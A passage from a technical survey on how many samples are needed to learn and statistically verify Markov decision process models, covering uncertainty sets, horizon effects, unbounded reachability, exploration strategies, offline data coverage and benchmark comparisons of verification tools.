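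Allowing for arbitrary properties takes far more data. Covering every possible set of next states, as the Weissman inequality does, multiplies the data needed by about S. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern for planning from logged data, where covering K rewards fixed in advance multiplies the data needed by a factor of log K, and covering every reward at once multiplies it by a factor of S. For data from runs, Ridel and Cohen give order SAH³/ε² trajectories for a list of rewards whose length is polynomial in S, A and H, which is a factor of S fewer than for arbitrary rewards.

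The saving in Ridel and Cohen's result appears only at very high accuracy. Their upper bound for the list has a second term, of order S²AH⁴/ε, which is larger than the first unless the error ε is below about 1/(SH). At ordinary accuracies, the bound therefore still grows with S². With 1,000 states and 50 steps, the error would have to be below about 0.00002 in a total reward of up to 50 for the saving to appear.

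An estimate of a set's probability can be badly wrong if the analyst chooses the set after seeing the data. If a row has 1,000 equally likely successors, 2,902 samples are enough to estimate the probability of one set chosen in advance to within 0.05. In those samples, about 445 of the successors will appear at most twice. Their true combined probability is about 0.45, but their observed frequency is only about 0.21. An analyst who picked out these successors because they were rare in the samples would underestimate their combined probability by more than half.

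An analyst can avoid this problem by using one batch of data to choose a property or train a policy, by any method, and a fresh batch to test the result. No correction is needed for choices made on the first batch, so certifying the finished policy takes 26,492 new runs.

The data requirement also grows as S² if the data must be enough to evaluate every policy, even for one known reward. Yin and Wang show why with a two-step problem. At the second step, each state offers one action worth 1 and another worth 0, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a set of states in which to collect the reward. Some policy collects it in exactly the set whose probability the estimated row gets most wrong, so the estimate of that policy's value is off by half the L1 distance between the estimated and true rows. Their lower bound covers all methods that evaluate policies through an estimated transition model.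 Evaluating only policies that are close to optimal in the estimated model doesn't require the extra factor of S.

Evaluating a shortlist of policies also takes few extra samples. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues group the samples into "worlds", each with one sampled next state for every combination of state, action and step. Any policy can be run in any world, and averaging its results over worlds estimates its value. The number of worlds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, so a shortlist of a thousand adds only about 7 to the logarithm in Hoeffding's bound. But there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is SH ln A. Since each world already contains SAH samples, evaluating every deterministic policy takes order S²A samples again.

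### Bound the value instead of each probability

An uncertainty set that contains the whole model gives valid bounds for every policy and property, and it has to be large enough to do this even when the verifier is checking only one property. With 2,902 samples per pair in the 1,000-state system, the observed frequency of moving into one fixed bad set is within 0.05 of the true probability for every pair. The L1 ball for the same data has a radius of 0.70, so a verifier that uses the ball has to allow for an error of 0.35 in that probability.

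Kueffner and colleagues reduce this waste with a test that bounds the average value directly, without a separate interval for each transition probability. Before each sample, the method predicts the next outcome from the earlier ones. For any candidate distribution Q, it then multiplies together, over all samples so far, the ratio

$$\frac{\text{predicted probability of the outcome}}{\text{probability of the outcome under } Q}.$$

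If Q is the true distribution, this product has an expected value of 1 at every sample size, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The method therefore discards each candidate whose product exceeds 1/δ and finds the worst average of V among the rest. When V is a failure probability, the worst candidate gives each successor r a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\text{count of } r}{\eta - V(r)},$$

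where η is a number above the largest V. Lowering η moves weight towards the harmful successors. A simple one-dimensional search finds the η at which the product equals 1/δ.

The pump's 100 trials (70 healthy, 20 worn, 10 broken) show the effect. Suppose the method predicts each outcome with probability (count so far + 1)/(trials so far + 3). The worst remaining candidate then assigns probability 0.248 to broken, and the failure bound is 0.285. This is lower than the 0.295 from the Hoeffding intervals, which also required the sample size to be fixed in advance. The new bound is valid whenever the engineer stops the trials.

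With this test, the amount of data needed still grows with the number of successors. The test's guarantee covers every V at once, because V changes during value iteration, so the lower bound for estimating a whole row still applies. In the paper's benchmarks, the best methods with one interval per transition needed only slightly more samples than this test.

### When the whole model is worth its price

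A simulation certificate covers one policy from one starting point. If the administrator changes the reboot rule, or the ring starts with three machines already down, the old runs don't cover the new case. A model with a valid uncertainty set can bound the failure probability under the new rule without more observations. It can also find the worst failure probability over all policies, which matters when an operator or an attacker makes some of the choices. Testing each policy separately is infeasible, since the ring has 21^1,048,576 policies even if we count only those that depend on just the current state.

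The model also lets engineers assess a policy before anyone runs it. A test with 4.6 million runs is reasonable in a simulator, but on real equipment a bad policy would cause the failures that the certificate is meant to rule out.

Learning the table saves samples only if the analyst will reuse it for enough policies. For the 1,000-state system, the 1.4 × 10^9 samples needed for an L1 error of 0.1 would be enough to simulate about 1,070 policies with 50-step runs. For the ring treated as a flat table, the samples needed for the same error would be enough to simulate 2.4 billion policies. Both figures understate how much reuse the table needs, because an L1 error of 0.1 in every row can add up over 50 steps to a much larger error than the 0.01 that simulation guarantees.

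## Allow for the horizon

How accurate each row of a learned model must be depends on how fast its errors add up over the steps of a run.

### Swap one step at a time

Let η be the largest total variation distance (half the L1 error) between an estimated row and the true row under the policy. To compare the two models over H steps, consider runs that follow the true model for the first k steps and the estimated model after that. Increasing k from 0 to H replaces the estimated model with the true one, one step at a time.

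Raising k by one changes the row used at a single step. The distribution of the state before that step stays the same. So does V(s′), the chance of failure after moving on to s′. From a state s, the swap therefore changes the failure probability by

$$\sum_{s'}\left(P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\right)V(s').$$

Since V lies between 0 and 1, this sum is at most η. After H swaps, the failure probability has changed by at most Hη.

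For the ring, an L1 error of 0.1 means η = 0.05, and over 50 steps the bound is 2.5, which is too large to constrain a probability. A final error of 0.05 requires η = 0.001, or an L1 error of 0.002, which is fifty times smaller and takes 2,500 times the data. The 1,000-state system then needs 3.5 × 10^8 samples per pair and 3.5 × 10^12 in all. The ring, treated as a flat table, needs 8 × 10^18, and the simulator that returned a million transitions per second would take 250,000 years to produce them.

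A certificate requires four times as much data. The true model and the worst model in the set can lie on opposite sides of the estimate, so with L1 balls of radius d, the robust value can exceed the true value by as much as Hd. Keeping that gap below 0.05 requires a radius of 0.001.

The bound is nearly exact in some systems. Suppose the true system never fails, but the estimated model fails with probability 0.001 at every step. Over 50 steps, the estimated failure probability is 0.049, and the bound is 0.05. For a larger per-step error η, the exact worst case over H steps is 1 − (1 − η)^H, which is still 0.92 for η = 0.05 and H = 50.

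### Why sampling errors add up more slowly

The swap argument allows every row to have the largest possible error in the harmful direction at every step. Sampling errors are milder. With n samples of a row, the error in the average of V is about σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of V after that step. If σ were 1/2 at every step, the errors could total H/(2√n), and n would have to grow as H² to keep that total fixed.

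But the outcome of a run cannot be highly uncertain at every step. If we recalculate the chance of failure after each step, it starts at the overall failure probability v and ends at 0 or 1. Each change averages zero given what has happened so far, so changes at different steps are uncorrelated. By the law of total variance, their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome, v(1 − v), which is at most 1/4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of the H standard deviations to √H/2. The total error is therefore about √H/(2√n), so n only has to grow as H rather than H², which for 50 steps means fifty times less data.

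The minimax rate for discounted rewards grows as 1/(1 − γ)³ for the same reason, whereas adding up worst cases would give a fourth power. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with the span, the difference in value between the best and the worst starting state. This is possible because adding a constant to every state's value doesn't change the variance. If 1/(1 − γ) is 1,000 and the span is 20, the leading term of the bound falls by a factor of 50. A plant that soon recovers from any fault has a small span. A system with irreversible failures may gain nothing, because the span can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) if each safe step earns 1 and a failure ends all reward.

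An analyst who uses L1 balls also loses the saving from the variance, because an L1 ball allows the average of V to shift by half the radius times the range of V, however small σ is. Sets that discard models by their likelihood, as Kueffner and colleagues' test does, keep most of the saving on large samples, because the shift they allow is roughly proportional to σ.

### When the horizon nearly disappears

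Part of the dependence on H in published bounds comes from how reward is scaled. If ε is measured as a fraction of the largest possible total reward, H, the reward-free bound S²AH²/ε² becomes S²A/ε². A reachability probability is already on this scale, because it equals the expected total reward when the first entry into the bad set earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

Li, Wang and Yang (2021) recount the history of this question in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting the total reward to 1 so that long and short problems could be compared fairly. They conjectured that the number of runs would still have to grow as a power of H. The first sign that they were wrong came from *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019), whose bound on regret (the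 reward lost while learning) includes H only in terms that stop mattering as the number of runs grows. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) refuted the conjecture with a method whose required number of runs grows only as a power of log H.

The same holds when the data must work for every reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm that needs order S²A/ε² runs, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. Li and colleagues removed even the logarithm of H, so the number of runs their method needs doesn't depend on the horizon. The same runs are enough to estimate the value of every policy to within ε.

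These results are possible because a row matters in proportion to how often runs use it, and runs that use a row often also sample it often. They come with conditions:

- The total reward of every run is at most 1, and no reward is negative.
- The transition probabilities are the same at every step. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) notes that letting them vary usually adds a factor of √H to a regret bound, which corresponds to a factor of H in the number of runs.
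- The unit is a run of H steps, or a batch of H calls to a sampling oracle. The number of transitions still grows at least in proportion to H.

Removing the last logarithm is only of theoretical interest, because the resulting bounds grow so quickly with the number of states. Li and colleagues' bound is (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ runs, or S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches with a sampling oracle. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.05, the second bound is 8 × 10^25 batches, ignoring constants. By comparison, the natural logarithm of H only rises from 3.9 to 8.5 when the horizon grows from 50 steps to 5,000.

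### Remove the time limit

Many requirements have no deadline; the system only has to reach its goal before it fails. The bound Hη is then useless for any η above zero, and two small systems show that this difficulty actually occurs.

If each step from a state leads to the goal with probability p, to failure with probability q, and otherwise back to the same state, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is p/(p + q). This probability is 0.5 if p and q are both 10^-4. It falls to 0.33 if q is really 2 × 10^-4, although the row has changed by an L1 distance of only 0.0002. When p and q are both 10^-4, ten thousand samples contain on average one move to the goal and one to failure, and there is a 14% chance that they contain neither.

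Only moves out of the state provide information about p/(p + q). By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 of them are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, and collecting them takes about 5.3 million samples. Putting separate Hoeffding intervals around p and q requires half-widths of 10^-5, which takes 30 billion samples. With a deadline of 50 steps, this problem would not arise, because the failure probability could not exceed 0.005 if q is 10^-4.

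The other system is a random walk on positions 0 to 100. It starts at 50, moves up or down by one at each step, succeeds at 100 and fails at 0. If it moves up with probability b, it succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^{50}}.$$

A fair walk (b = 0.50) succeeds half the time, but increasing b to 0.51 raises the success probability to 0.88. The walk is this sensitive, even though no transition is rare, because it lasts 2,500 steps on average and a slight bias accumulates.

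Estimating the success probability to within 0.05 requires knowing b to within 0.001. If all 99 inner positions share one value of b, that takes 2.6 million samples in total. If each position has its own value, the errors of the separate estimates largely cancel. A rectangular uncertainty set doesn't account for this cancellation, because it contains the model in which b is off in the same direction at every position. Making the robust value equally tight takes about 75 times as many samples per position, ignoring logarithms.

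### Relative error instead of absolute error

In the first system, the accuracy of the answer depends on the error in p as a fraction of p. With an absolute error of 10^-4, p could be zero or twice its estimate, whereas a relative error of 10% in both p and q keeps the answer between 0.45 and 0.55.

This also holds for larger systems, because of a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell for the probability of leaving a set of states at a particular exit. A selection consists of one outgoing transition from each state in the set, with no loops, and its weight is the product of the transition probabilities. The exit probability is the total weight of the selections that lead from the start to the chosen exit, divided by the total weight of all selections. For the single state, this is p divided by p + q.

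Each product has at most S factors. If every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + r, the numerator and the denominator each change by a factor of at most (1 + r)^S, and their ratio by at most (1 + r)^(2S). Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses this to show that the values of two models with the same possible transitions differ by at most

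$$(1+r)^{2S}-1.$$

The bound holds for MDPs and games, and for a wide class of properties without a time limit. Chatterjee shows that it has the right order for small errors, using a chain with absorbing states at both ends, much like the random walk. On a chain twice as long, errors therefore have to be about half as large to have the same effect. The constant is less exact. For the walk, the formula gives a required relative error of 0.00024, but 0.002 is enough.

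To estimate a probability p to within relative error r takes about 3 ln(2/δ′)/(pr²) samples, by a Chernoff bound. Setting r to about ε/(2S) and p to p_min gives

$$n \approx \frac{12\,S^2\ln(2/\delta')}{p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per pair. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, p_min = 0.001, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 10^14, compared with the 3.5 × 10^8 that suffice for 50 steps. An analyst who uses Hoeffding intervals needs a half-width of εp_min/(2S), so the cost grows as 1/p_min², and here it is about 170 times higher still.

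The formula requires the same relative accuracy everywhere, which is often unnecessary. Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, require it only for frequent transitions. They study chains in which every state can reach every other. For each group of states, they take the long-run frequency of leaving it, and let ζ be the lowest of these frequencies. A transition counts as frequent if its long-run frequency is at least a small fixed fraction of ζ. When the relative error of every frequent transition is at most β, the long-run share of time in each state has a relative error of at most 18βL, and the exit probabilities are off by less than 12βL, where L depends only on S.

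In their example, the chain moves from state 1 to state 3 with a small probability and otherwise to state 2, then returns to state 1 from either. Adding a small chance of moving from 3 to 2 is an infinite relative change, since that transition was impossible before. But it hardly affects the long-run share of time spent in each state, because the chain rarely visits state 3. The number of samples needed from a single run therefore depends on how often the rarest relevant transition occurs, not on p_min alone. If that frequency is f, the run has to last about 1/(fβ²) steps.

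Their theorem shows which errors matter, but its constants don't give a usable sample size. L is 27 for three states and about 1.3 × 10^11 for ten, so with ten states an error of 5% in the long-run shares would need β of about 2 × 10^-14.

Su and Rosenblum (2013) take a more practical approach in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*. They compute a condition number for each uncertain row, which is the change in a reachability probability per unit of L1 error in that row. It is 2,500 for the state with two rare exits. In the random walk it is 0.5 for the middle position and 0.01 for the positions next to the ends, so samples from the middle are far more useful. These numbers hold only for very small errors and if impossible transitions stay impossible. They are a good guide to where to sample but cannot replace a valid uncertainty set.

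### What no amount of data can settle

All the relative-error bounds for unlimited horizons assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, or at least which ones matter. Chatterjee's counterexample has two states. In one model, the system stays in the first state forever, while in another it moves to the second state with probability ε > 0 at each step. However small ε is, the chance of ever reaching the second state is 0 in the first model and 1 in the other.

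Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, derive a limit on verification from this. They ask whether samples can show that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. As proof, they look for a ranking supermartingale, a function that gives each state a non-negative rank, such that the rank falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. In a finite MDP, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

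In their example, one state moves to the target with probability ε and otherwise stays put. Seeing that move with probability 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε samples. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no sample budget that depends only on S, A and δ is always enough. A verifier cannot check a proposed ranking either, because the ranking is right if ε is positive and wrong if ε is zero.

Their proof that nobody can learn a certificate has a gap that is easy to close. It assumes that a learner cannot give a correct ranking before seeing the rare move, but in their three-state example the ranks 2, 1 and 0 are correct for every positive ε, so a learner could guess them. An example with two states, a and b, and two possible models closes the gap. In the first model, a leads to b and b to the target. In the second, b leads to a and a to the target. All these moves have probability ε. The ranking must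 put a above b in the first model and b above a in the second, so no single guess works for both.

The same problem arises when choosing a policy. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements such as "always stay upright" or "eventually reach the goal". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy for an LTL formula from a number of samples that depends only on S, A, ε and δ if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. In their example, one of two actions leads to the goal with a tiny probability and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Until the learner samples one of these transitions, it can only guess which action is better. The theorem applies even with a sampling oracle.

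For some problems, no finite number of samples is enough, even when the true model is fixed. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the aim is to find the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost, with no limit on time. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, give an instance in which the learner can either go straight to the goal at a cost of 1/2 or wait at no cost. In the true model, waiting never changes the state. Suppose the learner stops after n samples, all of which show no movement. Two other models could still produce these samples. In both, waiting has a 1/n chance per step of changing the state. It leads to the goal in the first model, which makes waiting the better choice, and to a state where reaching the goal costs 1 in the second, which makes it the worse one. Each of these models produces n samples without movement about 37% of the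 time, so whichever action the learner prefers, its expected cost will be 1/2 above the optimum far too often in one of them.

Prior knowledge of the time scale solves this problem. If every step costs at least c_min, the best policy takes at most B/c_min steps on average, where B is its expected cost from the worst starting state. Chen and colleagues show that order B³SA/(c_min ε²) samples are then necessary and, up to logarithms, sufficient. An analyst who already knows that the best policy takes at most T steps on average can replace B/c_min with T. The learner needs enough samples for the longest time scale it cannot rule out, even if the best policy is fast.

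### What p_min makes possible

A known p_min removes all these counterexamples, because a transition can no longer hide behind an arbitrarily small probability. Ashok and colleagues use the resulting stopping rule. After

$$\frac{\ln\delta'}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

samples of a pair, the chance of having missed a particular successor is at most δ′. With 1,000 states, one action each, p_min = 0.001 and a total failure probability of 0.01, this comes to 18,412 samples per state for finding every possible transition.

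That is enough to decide whether the system reaches a target with probability 1, because that depends only on which transitions are possible. In the ring with the failure rates from the Power-UCT version, for example, any state can be followed by one with ten machines down. With no time limit, the bad event is therefore certain whatever the administrator does, so only the version with a deadline is worth checking.

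Akshay and colleagues take a more expensive route. They learn a model accurate enough for its expected times to the target to serve as a ranking in the true system. If D is the largest number of moves that any state needs to reach the target by its shortest path, their sample size is polynomial in D/(p_min/2)^D, so it grows exponentially with D. They leave open whether this growth is necessary. With a sampling oracle it is not, if any valid ranking will do. Once the possible transitions are known, give a state at distance d the rank

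$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{p_{\min}}{2}\right)^j.$$

A step towards the target has probability at least p_min, and it lowers the rank enough to outweigh any possible rise. This ranking is valid for every model with the same transitions and the same p_min (below 1), so the analyst doesn't need accurate probabilities.

Their own tests also suggest that the accuracy condition is too strict. For each of seven small systems, they computed a ranking on one model and checked it on a slightly altered one. The condition failed for three of the seven, but the ranking remained valid in all of them.

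Simulation without a time limit needs p_min as well, because an unfinished run might still reach the goal. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) gives a method that tests during each run whether it has entered a set of states it cannot leave. Earlier methods with confidence bounds also needed the number of states, the transition graph or a measure of how quickly the chain mixes.

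### Intervals that include zero

If a transition's interval in an interval MDP includes zero, the worst case can be a model without that transition. If the earlier state with two rare exits has an interval of 0 to 0.0002 for the goal and 0.00005 to 0.00015 for failure, the set contains a model in which the goal is unreachable, so the bound on the probability of ever failing is 1. Narrowing the intervals doesn't lower this bound as long as the goal's interval includes zero. If the lower end of the goal's interval rises to 0.00005, the bound falls to 0.75. With a deadline of 50 steps, the bound is below 0.0075 in both cases.

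A verifier therefore has to consider which transitions exist as well as how likely they are. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an interval MDP stable if every interval either excludes zero or contains only zero. All models in a stable set have the same transition graph, so the verifier can analyse the graph once, as for an ordinary MDP. In an unstable set, an imaginary opponent can delete transitions while the system runs, so verification becomes a game against that opponent.

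Standard shortcuts can then give wrong answers. One shortcut finds the states from which success is certain and maximises the chance of reaching them. Bahmani and colleagues give an example that requires visiting certain states infinitely often. One action reaches the region of certain success with probability 1/3. Under the other action, the opponent can keep sending the system back to where it was, but doing so for ever satisfies the requirement, and if the opponent stops, the system succeeds with probability 2/3. The shortcut picks the first action and returns 1/3, although the second guarantees 2/3.

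Loops cause a related problem. If two states can lead to each other forever, value iteration from above may never lower their bounds, because each state's bound of 1 keeps the other's at 1. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) merge each such loop into a single state, which gives a reliable rule for when to stop iterating. Merging is sound if all distributions in each credal set have the same support. Otherwise the opponent may be able to trap the system in one part of a loop, and the loop's states can have different values.

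A transition that has occurred once in the data is certainly possible, so its lower bound can be positive, and an analyst who knows p_min can raise it to p_min. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable for this reason, but the argument covers only observed transitions. For all the others, stability requires an upper bound of exactly zero, which the analyst can justify only with a known support or with enough samples for the known p_min.

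## Collect the samples

The sample sizes for a learned table apply only when the analyst has enough observations of every state-action pair. Without a sampling oracle, the analyst must first steer the system into a state before trying an action there, and doing this inefficiently can require far more data than the estimation.

### Random actions and directed exploration

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves the system a step forward and any other action makes the last state unreachable for the rest of the run. With A actions and H steps, only one of the A^H action sequences leads to the last state, so random actions take about A^H runs to reach it once. For two actions and 50 steps, that is 1.1 × 10^15 runs. Rewards that come only at the end do not help, because,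 as *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) points out, a learner without an incentive to explore acts at random until it finds a reward.

An explorer that records the actions it has tried needs at most 51 runs. On each run, it goes back to the furthest state it can reach and tries a new action there. Each failed run rules out one wrong action, and there are (A − 1)H wrong actions. If transitions are random, it has to repeat each action many times, but the number of runs stays polynomial in S, A and H.

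Suilen and colleagues tested two methods on a similar chain of 30 states. The best of three actions moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start. Always choosing it takes 69 steps on average to reach the end, while random choices take 1.1 billion. Their two methods found the best policy after about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm, needed about 100,000. All three explored optimistically, by following the policy that looks best under the most favourable model in the set. The difference comes mainly from how fast their intervals shrink. One of the faster methods used the intervals that are too narrow to be valid, and the other's intervals have no coverage guarantee. The 100 trajectories were therefore enough to find a good policy but not to certify it.

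Chains like these are worst cases. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of MDPs under which random exploration is efficient.

### Reach every state worth reaching

The standard procedure, due to Jin and colleagues, first builds a set of policies and then samples from it. For each state and step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses this reward to search for the policies most likely to get there. On arrival, these policies choose an action at random. Each data-gathering run uses a policy picked at random from the whole set. Every state-action pair worth reaching then appears in the data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would under the policy that visits it most.

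States that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability can be left out. If the property is a reachability probability and the threshold is ε/(2SH), leaving these states out shifts the answer by at most ε/2, because there are SH combinations of state and step and an error at any of them changes the outcome of a run by at most 1. An error can change a total reward by up to H, so Jin and colleagues' proof uses the stricter threshold ε/(2SH²).

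For the ring with the failure rates from the Power-UCT version and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 4.8 × 10^-10. After the first step, every state with seven or more machines down falls below it. These are 94% of all states, but their combined probability is only about 0.00003. At later steps, states with many machines down become more likely, and the explorer has to learn more of them.

Ridel and Cohen replace the collection with a single exploration policy. After each run, they give every combination of state, action and step a reward of

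$$\frac{1}{c+N},$$

where N is the number of earlier runs that contained the combination and c is a constant of order SH², up to logarithms. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to these rewards before the next run, so rarely visited combinations attract it. The final exploration policy is the average of all the policies along the way.

The reward approximates the slope of a logarithm. Let μ(s, a, h) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s at step h. If μ* maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, then every other policy π satisfies

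$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a,h)}{\mu^*(s,a,h)} \le SAH,$$

because otherwise mixing a little of π into μ* would increase the sum. In N runs, μ* visits a combination about Nμ* times, which leaves an error of order 1/√(Nμ*). Weighting these errors by how often π uses each combination and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total of about H√(SA/N) for one reachability probability fixed in advance.

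Ridel and Cohen prove nearly the same inequality for the exploration policy they learn, but only for combinations that this policy visits with probability above a threshold of order ε/(SAH²), up to logarithms. Any policy spends at most order ε/H steps per run in the other combinations. This threshold is easier to check than Jin and colleagues' because the analyst can count the exploration policy's visits.

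Before the real sampling starts, learning one policy instead of many reduces the runs needed from order S⁴AH⁷/ε to order S²AH⁴/ε. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, H = 50 steps and an error of ε = 0.5 in a total reward of up to 50, the number of runs falls from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^14, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is still too many to be practical.

### When leaving states out is unsound

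The analyst should keep the states that the explorer skipped in the certificate, and can allow every possible distribution for their transitions. In the worst-case model, the system then fails as soon as it enters one of these states, so the failure bound includes the probability of reaching one. If that probability is small, the bound hardly rises.

The argument for ignoring rare states holds only for the same system, the same starting state and the actions that were available to the explorer. If the ring starts with eight machines down, states that were out of reach at the first step may be likely. A safety rule that keeps the explorer away from dangerous states causes the same problem if the deployed controller does not follow it. The time limit also matters, because a state that the system enters with probability 10^-6 per step is almost certain to occur eventually.

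A policy meant to be robust can still fail when the environment changes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) gives an example in which the training system always stays in a good state. The worst model in the fixed uncertainty set sometimes moves to a bad state, where the choice of action matters. The learner never sees that state, so no algorithm can find the right action, however many training runs it gets. A sampling oracle would solve this by returning samples from the bad state directly. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures the difficulty by how much more often the shifted system visits a state than the training system does. Efficient learning is possible only if this ratio is moderate.

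### How well a log covers a policy

For logged data, the coverage ratio of a policy π compares its visits with those of the logging policy:

$$C = \max_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a,h)}{\mu^{\text{log}}(s,a,h)}.$$

*Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the ratio equals 1 if the two policies are the same and is larger otherwise. For discounted rewards, Chen and colleagues give a lower bound of order SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for finding a near-optimal policy, where C is the ratio for the optimal policy. Planning with a model estimated from the logged data matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound is therefore the same as for a sampling oracle, but with SC in place of SA.

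The log only has to cover what the target policy does. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes this further by capping the numerator at 1/S, so a state that the target policy visits in every run doesn't need a proportionate share of the log. A log that must work for any policy has to cover every state-action pair. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) cites a lower bound of H³/(d_m ε²) for this case, where d_m is the smallest visitation probability in the log. If visits are spread evenly across pairs, d_m is 1/(SA) and the bound becomes SAH³/ε².

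The ratio C can be very large when the logging policy is random. In the combination lock, the correct policy reaches and takes the last action with probability 1, while a random policy does so with probability A^-H, so C is A^H.

The ratio is infinite if the policy takes an action that the logging policy never takes in that state. Suppose the ring's operators always rebooted a machine when two neighbours were down, and a new policy waits instead. The log would look the same whether waiting was harmless or disastrous, so collecting more data under the logging policy would not help. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the ratio for the optimal policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the logging policy. Another policy may still have a finite ratio, and the analyst can certify that one.

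### What verification tools need in practice

Early methods with guarantees for unlimited horizons were unusable. The method by Brázdil and colleagues needs to know only p_min and limits on the number of states and actions, but Kueffner and colleagues describe its sample counts as astronomical even for toy examples. Ashok and colleagues published the first practical algorithm in 2019. Kueffner and colleagues use it as their baseline and report that their own tool needs 50 times fewer samples on average.

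They tested 20 methods on 15 models with 62 to 345,120 states, including network protocols and a version of Pac-Man. The tool starts each run in the initial state and picks the actions that currently look best for reaching the goal. It knows which transitions are possible and stops when the answer is precise enough. The confidence level is 90% or 99%. For three of the models, all at 90% confidence, the average counts over ten repetitions were:

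| Model | States | State-action pairs | Allowed error | Samples, 2019 algorithm | Samples, value-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evade-mdp | 613 | 1,545 | 0.2 | 10.0 million | 317,000 |
| csma | 1,038 | 1,053 | 0.1 | 390,000 | 21,300 |
| manymecs | 62 | 122 | 0.05 | 1.94 million | 401,000 |

On these models, the reduction in samples is between 5-fold and 32-fold. The 50-fold average compares the 2019 algorithm with the best method on each model, and it counts any run longer than two minutes as twice the worst result. The 2019 algorithm timed out on at least two models, and the value-based test, which bounds the answer without separate intervals for the transitions, timed out on one of those. On average, the value-based test needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method, so its reduction relative to the 2019 algorithm is about 38-fold.

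That advantage is much smaller against a better version of the traditional approach. With Clopper–Pearson intervals and a less wasteful division of δ among the checks, sampling in batches needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method and about 4.5 times as many as the value-based test. The baseline already included the improvements from Meggendorfer and colleagues, who had reduced sample counts by up to two orders of magnitude by using narrower intervals and knowledge of the model's structure.

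These counts are far below the theoretical ones. For csma, the tool used about 20 samples per state-action pair. Learning every row to within an L1 error of 0.1 would take about 2,000 per pair, even if no row had more than two successors, and would still not guarantee an answer within 0.1 of the true value. The tool needs fewer samples because it mostly samples pairs that matter to the property, and because more than three quarters of the pairs have only one possible successor. But the benchmarks are a poor guide to systems like the ring. None averages more than three successors per pair, whereas each pair in the ring has at least 524,288. The allowed errors are also sometimes very large. For the second-largest model, with 189,703 states, it is 0.9, which leaves almost any probability possible.

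### Why ordinary intervals fail when sampling stops early

An ordinary interval can miss the true value each time it is checked. With ten evenly spaced checks, a textbook 95% interval based on the normal distribution misses at least once about 19% of the time. If the checks never end, a miss is certain. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an average keeps returning to the order of √(ln ln n/n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n. Kueffner and colleagues use this to prove that, for a transition with probability 1/2, every interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate will miss at some point. Stopping when the interval looks narrow can make sampling more likely to end on a miss. For example, a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky streak without failures can both end the sampling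 and produce an interval that misses the true value. A valid procedure uses a confidence sequence or divides δ among the checks beforehand.

### Signs that the data are insufficient

The simplest check is to compute a policy's best value over the uncertainty set as well as its worst. For the pump, the best value is 0.029 and the worst is 0.295 after 100 trials. After 10,000 trials they are much closer, at 0.125 and 0.155. If even the best value violates the requirement, more data will almost certainly not make the policy meet it.

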